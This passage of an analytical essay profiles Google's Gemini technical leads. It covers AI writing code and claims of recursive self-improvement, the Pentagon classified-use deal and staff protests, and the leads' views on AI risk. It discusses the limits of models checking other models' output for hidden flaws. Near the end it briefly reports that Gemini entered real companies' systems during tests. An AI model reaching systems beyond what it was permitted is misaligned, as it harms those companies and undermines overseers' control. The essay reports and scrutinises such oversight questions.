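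Shazeer's reply is a strong argument against the idea that people inherit a large store of knowledge, but a weaker one against the idea that they inherit a very good way of learning. A short program can be extremely hard to find, and evolution had hundreds of millions of years to produce this one. The program that trains a language model is also tiny compared with the data, and it took researchers decades to write. Both men could be right if evolution did a huge amount of work and the result was a compact learning method, which is what Shazeer wanted Google to find for its models.

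Kavukcuoglu was more impressed by how much Google can still fit into its models, which he said are not much bigger than those of three or four years ago. He concluded that better algorithms could get a lot more out of the same designs.

Vinyals had made a similar case in public six months earlier. When Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025, he wrote on X that its improvement came from better pre-training and post-training. He saw "no walls in sight", though many people thought that scaling, or improving models with more computing power and data, had stopped working. His view has held up well. Less than a year later, Gemini 4 Argon scored far higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same index, and Google attributed the gain partly to more computing power. The delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro are some evidence against his view, but Google's engineers blamed them on weak coding, not a limit to scaling.

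### Testing models, and teaching them after release

Vinyals thought researchers had underrated how hard it is to evaluate a model. If test questions leak into the training data, the model can score well by memorizing the answers. Even a clean test may measure something users do not care about. He said the job had changed as researchers moved from tables of numbers in papers to complaints from real users.

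Dean's answer was to learn from those users. Google had done this for years in Search, where engineers can tell from people's behavior which results are bad. He wanted Gemini to handle anything people might ask, and thought a large number of users would reveal where it fell short.

Relying on user feedback is sensible, but that feedback comes from people who already use a product and reflects what they already use it for. Most of Google's users were searching and chatting, so they could not tell Google much about what professional programmers wanted from a coding agent, the area where it had fallen behind.

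The leads also hoped that models would soon learn from experience after release. One of the four described a model that would update a store of knowledge as it worked, without changing its weights. He said early versions existed but were not yet good enough for everyone to want to turn them on. As an example of the problem, Kilpatrick said that a model with access to personal information will sometimes mention a friend's birthday party in an unrelated answer.

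### Who worked on what

Kavukcuoglu explained how the four divided the work, which their job titles had not made clear. He said Dean concentrated on hardware and Shazeer on models. Vinyals had also worked on models but was now "very deep into agents", meaning systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Kavukcuoglu himself looked after Gemini's overall direction, its place in Google's products and the efficiency of the operation.

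Kavukcuoglu's account is probably the best evidence available, because he gave it in front of the other three and none of them objected. Dean had just described his own work in the same way, saying he was spending much of his time on what chips for running finished models should look like. Dean also appeared with Kavukcuoglu on another panel at the conference, about the effect of hardware on a model's speed, according to PPC Land's *Inside Google I/O 2026*. But Kavukcuoglu was describing the spring of 2026, and the work may have been divided differently in earlier years.

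Kavukcuoglu could not recall any major disagreements among them. Shazeer said "reality" settles arguments, because people look at experimental results and see what works. Dean described a routine in which many researchers run small experiments, present the results and combine the promising ones. That may well be how Gemini usually works, but four executives on their employer's program were unlikely to describe a serious quarrel.

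Their circumstances affected other answers too. In May, Kavukcuoglu called having this particular group together "one of the most important factors in our success". By November the other three had left. 财联社's *谷歌连发“王炸”模型，逆袭背后秘诀何在？* (2026), a Chinese news agency's account of an interview with him, reports him saying that departures are common in AI and that these had not affected operations. He may have believed both statements, but neither is good evidence of how much the three mattered, because he had every reason to praise the colleagues sitting next to him in May and to reassure his staff and Alphabet's investors in November.

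### Models that help to build models

Kilpatrick asked the leads what they would be announcing at the same conference in 2027. Kavukcuoglu predicted that Google would be relying on its models, at least in experiments, to improve parts of Gemini, and would probably be talking about the results. Dean went further and said he expected models and agents to generate "significant components of our models", with researchers guiding them.

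Dean had made a related forecast in May 2025, telling a conference held by the investment firm Sequoia Capital that AI could probably work at the level of a junior engineer within about a year. He was roughly right. By September 2026, AI was writing more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). People still had to repeatedly guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes, but junior engineers also need a lot of guidance.

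In November, Kavukcuoglu said that the larger forecast was also coming true. He told Stephen Morris of the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan ran the interview in Arabic under the headline *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها* (2026), or "DeepMind: our AI models develop themselves". 财联社 reports that he also credited self-improvement with the faster pace of releases. 财联社 and The News International both paraphrase him on this point, and neither names a part of Gemini 4 that a model designed.

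A month earlier, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) had found that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", which sounds like the opposite. It also found that AI was automating some parts of the research while people remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google's internal index of its models' abilities had been rising at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

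The two statements are compatible if Kavukcuoglu meant only that AI helps with the work. A laboratory can use such help every day without its research as a whole going much faster. If writing code takes up 20% of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the other 80% of the work still takes as long as before. The project then takes 82% of its original time, which makes it only about 1.2 times as fast.

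One of the four had made much the same point in May, when Kilpatrick said he would be impressed by an agent that could work for 30 days without stopping. The lead replied that the agent would spend 29 and a half of those days waiting, because the software tools it depends on were designed for people, so making the model faster would save half a day at most.

Things may also have changed between the two statements. Google's report was about Argon, and by the time of the interview the laboratory had released three more models. But the share of code changes with about 75% AI involvement had already risen from nearly 44% in April to 91% in September, and Google still found no significant acceleration in October. Self-improvement would have had to become a major cause of progress very suddenly, in the following weeks. The quick releases are weak evidence that it did. 财联社 describes the four models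 as tuned differently, some for speed and some for deeper research, so Google could have done much of the underlying work once.

Kavukcuoglu also gave a more ordinary explanation in the same interview. He said Google had seen what it needed to invest in six or seven months before, and that those investments were now producing results. That timing puts the decisions in April or May, when Dean, Vinyals and Shazeer were all still at Google.

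Google had something to gain from each statement. A company that finds in a safety report that AI is not speeding up its research avoids awkward questions about whether it is still in control, while in a newspaper interview self-improvement sounds like success. Google co-founder Sergey Brin had described the company's goal in a memo as "AI takeoff, or AI that can improve itself", according to The Information, which Turing Post cites. Alphabet had also recently lost nearly $500 billion in market value in a day, as investors worried about its plan to spend up to $205 billion on AI in 2026.

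The October finding is still the better evidence, because Google published figures and explained how it reached them, while Kavukcuoglu's claim is a paraphrased remark without a number. AI has probably helped Google's researchers a great deal with parts of their work, especially code. To show that AI caused the recent gains, Google would have to publish something like the time and computing power that comparable research projects needed before and after its researchers began relying on agents.

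## What the leads have said and done about safety and military use

None of the four leads had safety as his main job. In the first Gemini report, Google credited safety work to Jilin Chen, who was one level below them. As overall technical leads, Dean and Vinyals presumably had some authority over Chen's work, but the credits don't show any decisions either of them made about it.

Google has since divided responsibility for safety. In early 2024 Google DeepMind set up an AI safety and alignment organization under Anca Dragan, a computer scientist from the University of California, Berkeley. By 2025 it also had two internal safety councils. Helen King and Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, chaired one. Shane Legg, a co-founder, led the other, which dealt with the risks of much more capable systems. Kavukcuoglu's promotion in August 2026 probably made him the most senior person below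 Pichai with responsibility for the models' safety.

The technical leads had less control over decisions about customers. In February 2026 Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, asked Dean how to get Google to stop serving immigration agencies. According to Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Dean suggested writing to Pichai, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud. None of the three replied.

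### Dean and the Anthropic brief

Dean has said more in public about military AI than the other leads. In 2018 he and Hassabis signed a pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which can kill people without a human decision. He returned to the subject in February 2026, when the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic.

Anthropic had a contract for military use of its Claude models, but would not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company a Friday deadline to agree. Telecom Live's *Google AI scientist Jeff Dean may have just agreed* reports that Dean supported both of Anthropic's limits on X within hours of the ultimatum. He also wrote that mass surveillance "violates the Fourth Amendment",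 the part of the US Constitution that restricts searches (Field, 2026, *The messy politics behind Google's big AI shakeup*).

Anthropic refused. The government canceled its contracts and declared it a "supply-chain risk", a label previously used only for foreign companies, according to Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026). Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9. Hours later, Dean and more than 30 other employees of Google and OpenAI supported the company in an amicus brief, a document in which outsiders advise a court. The signers asked the court for permission to file it, and the case went to Judge Rita Lin, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Jeff Dean, Google Chief Scientist, and other AI researchers at Google* (2026).

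The brief's main arguments were that punishing Anthropic would damage the American AI industry and discourage open debate about the technology's risks, and that Anthropic's worries were technically sound. The signers wrote that even the best current AI is not safe or reliable enough to pick and kill targets on its own, and they opposed letting the government use it to spy on Americans en masse. They accepted that there were various ways to set such limits but insisted that the limits had to exist. Protect Democracy, whose lawyers filed the brief, includes this passage in *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* (2026).

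Dean and the other signers all acted in a personal capacity, as one of them stressed in the blog post *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War* (Irpan, 2026). Microsoft filed a brief as a company, but Google did not, though Turner had sent its lawyers several memos suggesting that it do so.

A signer could back Anthropic in court without thinking the Pentagon had to accept its terms. Irpan, for example, thought the government had every right to drop a contract it disliked, but objected to it trying to wreck Anthropic's business afterwards. Dean's view may have been different. His posts support the limits themselves, and they are better evidence of his views than a text that dozens of people signed.

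The New York Times reported on March 18, in a passage that Turner quotes, that the signatures of Dean and his Google colleagues had added to doubts about the company within the government. Google had given up Project Maven, a drone-footage contract, after staff protests in 2018, and some officials feared it would back out again.

### Google's own Pentagon deal

On April 27, 2026, Google amended an existing contract to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Google signed at 4 p.m., according to a person familiar with the deal cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

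That same day, more than 600 employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work. Over 20 directors and vice presidents signed it, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). The employees mainly argued that if secrecy kept Google from seeing what the military was doing with Gemini, the company could not prevent harmful uses or even find out about them. The letter later reached about a thousand signatures.

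According to the letter's organizers, Google had proposed contract language to keep Gemini out of domestic mass surveillance, and out of autonomous weapons without appropriate human control. The weaker final wording states that Gemini "is not intended for" such uses and "should not be used for" them. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites legal experts who say this does not oblige the Pentagon to do anything. *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that Google also has no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions.

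Google also agreed to adjust the models' safety settings when the government asks, while OpenAI says it kept full discretion over its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee some protection against mass surveillance and Google's did not. He was comparing incomplete texts, and still-secret parts of OpenAI's contract could undo that guarantee.

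Google defended the deal as responsible. A spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that the company was proud to support national security, and listed uses such as logistics, translation, cybersecurity and fleet maintenance. The spokesperson said Google still believed AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". Kent Walker, Alphabet's president of global affairs, answered the protests in a memo that argued working with governments would help democracies benefit from the technology (*Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations*).

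Google turns down some military work. In February, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. But a review like that depends on knowing what the product is for. The drone contest had an obvious purpose, but a general-purpose model on a classified network could be used both to translate cables and to pick targets.

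### Turner's appeal to Dean

Turner had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, and most of his plan depended on Dean. He reasoned that Google could ignore the resignations of 100 ordinary engineers but not the loss of its chief scientist. In late February he got about 250 colleagues to sign a petition asking Dean to oppose a deal without limits. He also encouraged Dean to sign the Anthropic brief, which Dean did.

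On March 17 Turner and Dean had lunch in Mountain View. Turner brought a 25-page proposal he had written on his vacation days. It would have ruled out AI targeting without human control and mass profiling, while allowing uses such as missile defense. A seven-person review body, including two people from Google Cloud, would advise on contracts. Google's leaders could overrule it, but a yearly report to all AI employees would record every time they did. Turner wanted Dean to head this body, but Dean did not take up the idea. Turner has not described the rest of the conversation.

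Turner then sent the proposal to Hassabis, who referred it to two senior policy employees. They passed Turner on to junior colleagues and never gave him a verdict. He learned of the deal late at night from a group chat and left Google on June 9. Another researcher, Andreas Kirsch, called the contract's limits "meaningless weasel words" but did not say he was resigning over them.

In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner (2026) guesses that Dean never threatened to leave, arguing that the contract would otherwise contain at least some binding limits. The lack of such limits is weak evidence, because the Pentagon had just blacklisted one company for insisting on them, so Pichai could have faced such a threat and still signed. But if Bullock is right about OpenAI's contract, the Pentagon was willing to make some concessions, and Google might have got more by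 pushing harder.

Turner also argued that Dean's 2018 pledge required him to resign or explain himself. Whether it did depends on what counts as "support". Google had not agreed to build a weapon, and a DeepMind researcher who opposed the deal told Nolan that models like Gemini are still too large and slow to run on a drone. Turner answers that Google gave up its power to refuse such uses even though the customer wants autonomous weapons, and that not knowing what the customer does is no excuse. His argument is stronger against the company than against Dean, who did not sign the contract and may have opposed it privately.

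Dean does not appear to have publicly replied to Turner or commented on the deal. He left in August, and the only reason he has given is that he and his co-founders wanted the fun and freedom of a startup. Pichai tried over several meetings to keep them, according to a Wired report that Turner added to *Why I left Google DeepMind*. Turner wrote that it was good that Dean had honored his pledge by leaving, but acknowledged that no public information connected the departure to the Pentagon.

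Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group The Midas Project, told Field that the deal may have contributed to Dean's departure, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also thought it possible. Neither claimed inside knowledge. Dean told The New York Times that his own company could make choices against its financial interest, which is equally consistent with their theory and with an ordinary wish for independence.

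Shazeer, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu seem to have said nothing publicly about the deal either. This doesn't mean they supported it, since the great majority of Google's employees also said nothing.

### Dean and Shazeer on the risks of advanced AI

In a February 2025 interview with Dean and Shazeer, Dwarkesh Patel asked what would happen if AI systems began improving themselves quickly. Dean placed himself between people who expect AI to overwhelm humanity and people who see nothing to worry about. He wanted companies and governments to steer the technology toward uses such as education and health care. He saw keeping it under control as an engineering problem and cited aircraft software as evidence that engineers can build reliable systems for dangerous jobs.

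The comparison is encouraging but incomplete. Engineers write aircraft software to a detailed specification and can check each part against it. A language model's behavior comes from training instead, and engineers learn much of what the model does by testing it.

Shazeer hoped that checking text would be easier than writing it, so that language models could catch dangerous output from other models. The LaMDA paper, which he co-wrote, describes an early version of this, in which a chatbot generates several possible replies, scores each one for safety and discards those that score too low. Such checking works best when the danger is visible in the text, as in instructions for making a poison. A checker would have more trouble with a subtle flaw hidden in thousands of lines of code, especially if it had learned from the same data as the model it was checking and had the same weaknesses.

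Shazeer also said that safety matters commercially, because a company can release only what it can keep safe. By then his own startup, Character.AI, was facing lawsuits alleging that it had failed to keep its product safe. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company, Shazeer, De Freitas and Google in federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after months of talking to a Character.AI chatbot. She alleged that the defendants had offered a dangerous product to children without adequate safeguards, and that Google shared the blame because it had helped develop the technology. Google said it had no part in designing or running Character.AI's models.

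In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to go forward, including claims against Google. She ruled only that the claims would be valid if Garcia's account of the facts was true. Families in other states, including Texas and Colorado, brought similar suits. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial, so no jury decided whether Shazeer was personally at fault. The suits were about Character.AI's product and are not evidence about his work on Gemini.

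### Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu

Vinyals has said very little in public about safety. He co-wrote the Gopher paper with dozens of others. It examines how toxic language and bias change as models grow, but a paper with that many authors cannot show what he personally thinks.

Kavukcuoglu's most recent statement came in the November 2026 interview in which he credited self-improvement for some of Gemini's progress. He said Google would keep human oversight to reduce the risks of more capable systems, according to The News International, which paraphrases him and gives no details. A firm commitment would specify which decisions need a person's approval, such as starting a large training run or giving a model access to the internet, and who could stop the work.

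In September, about a month after Kavukcuoglu took over the laboratory, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered real companies' systems during tests. He does not seem to have explained publicly how the oversight he promised would prevent this from happening again.

The amount of work that people still do on the laboratory's code reflects how much help the models currently need, so it is no substitute for a firm commitment. It will probably fall as the models improve, unless Google requires people to check changes that the models could make alone.
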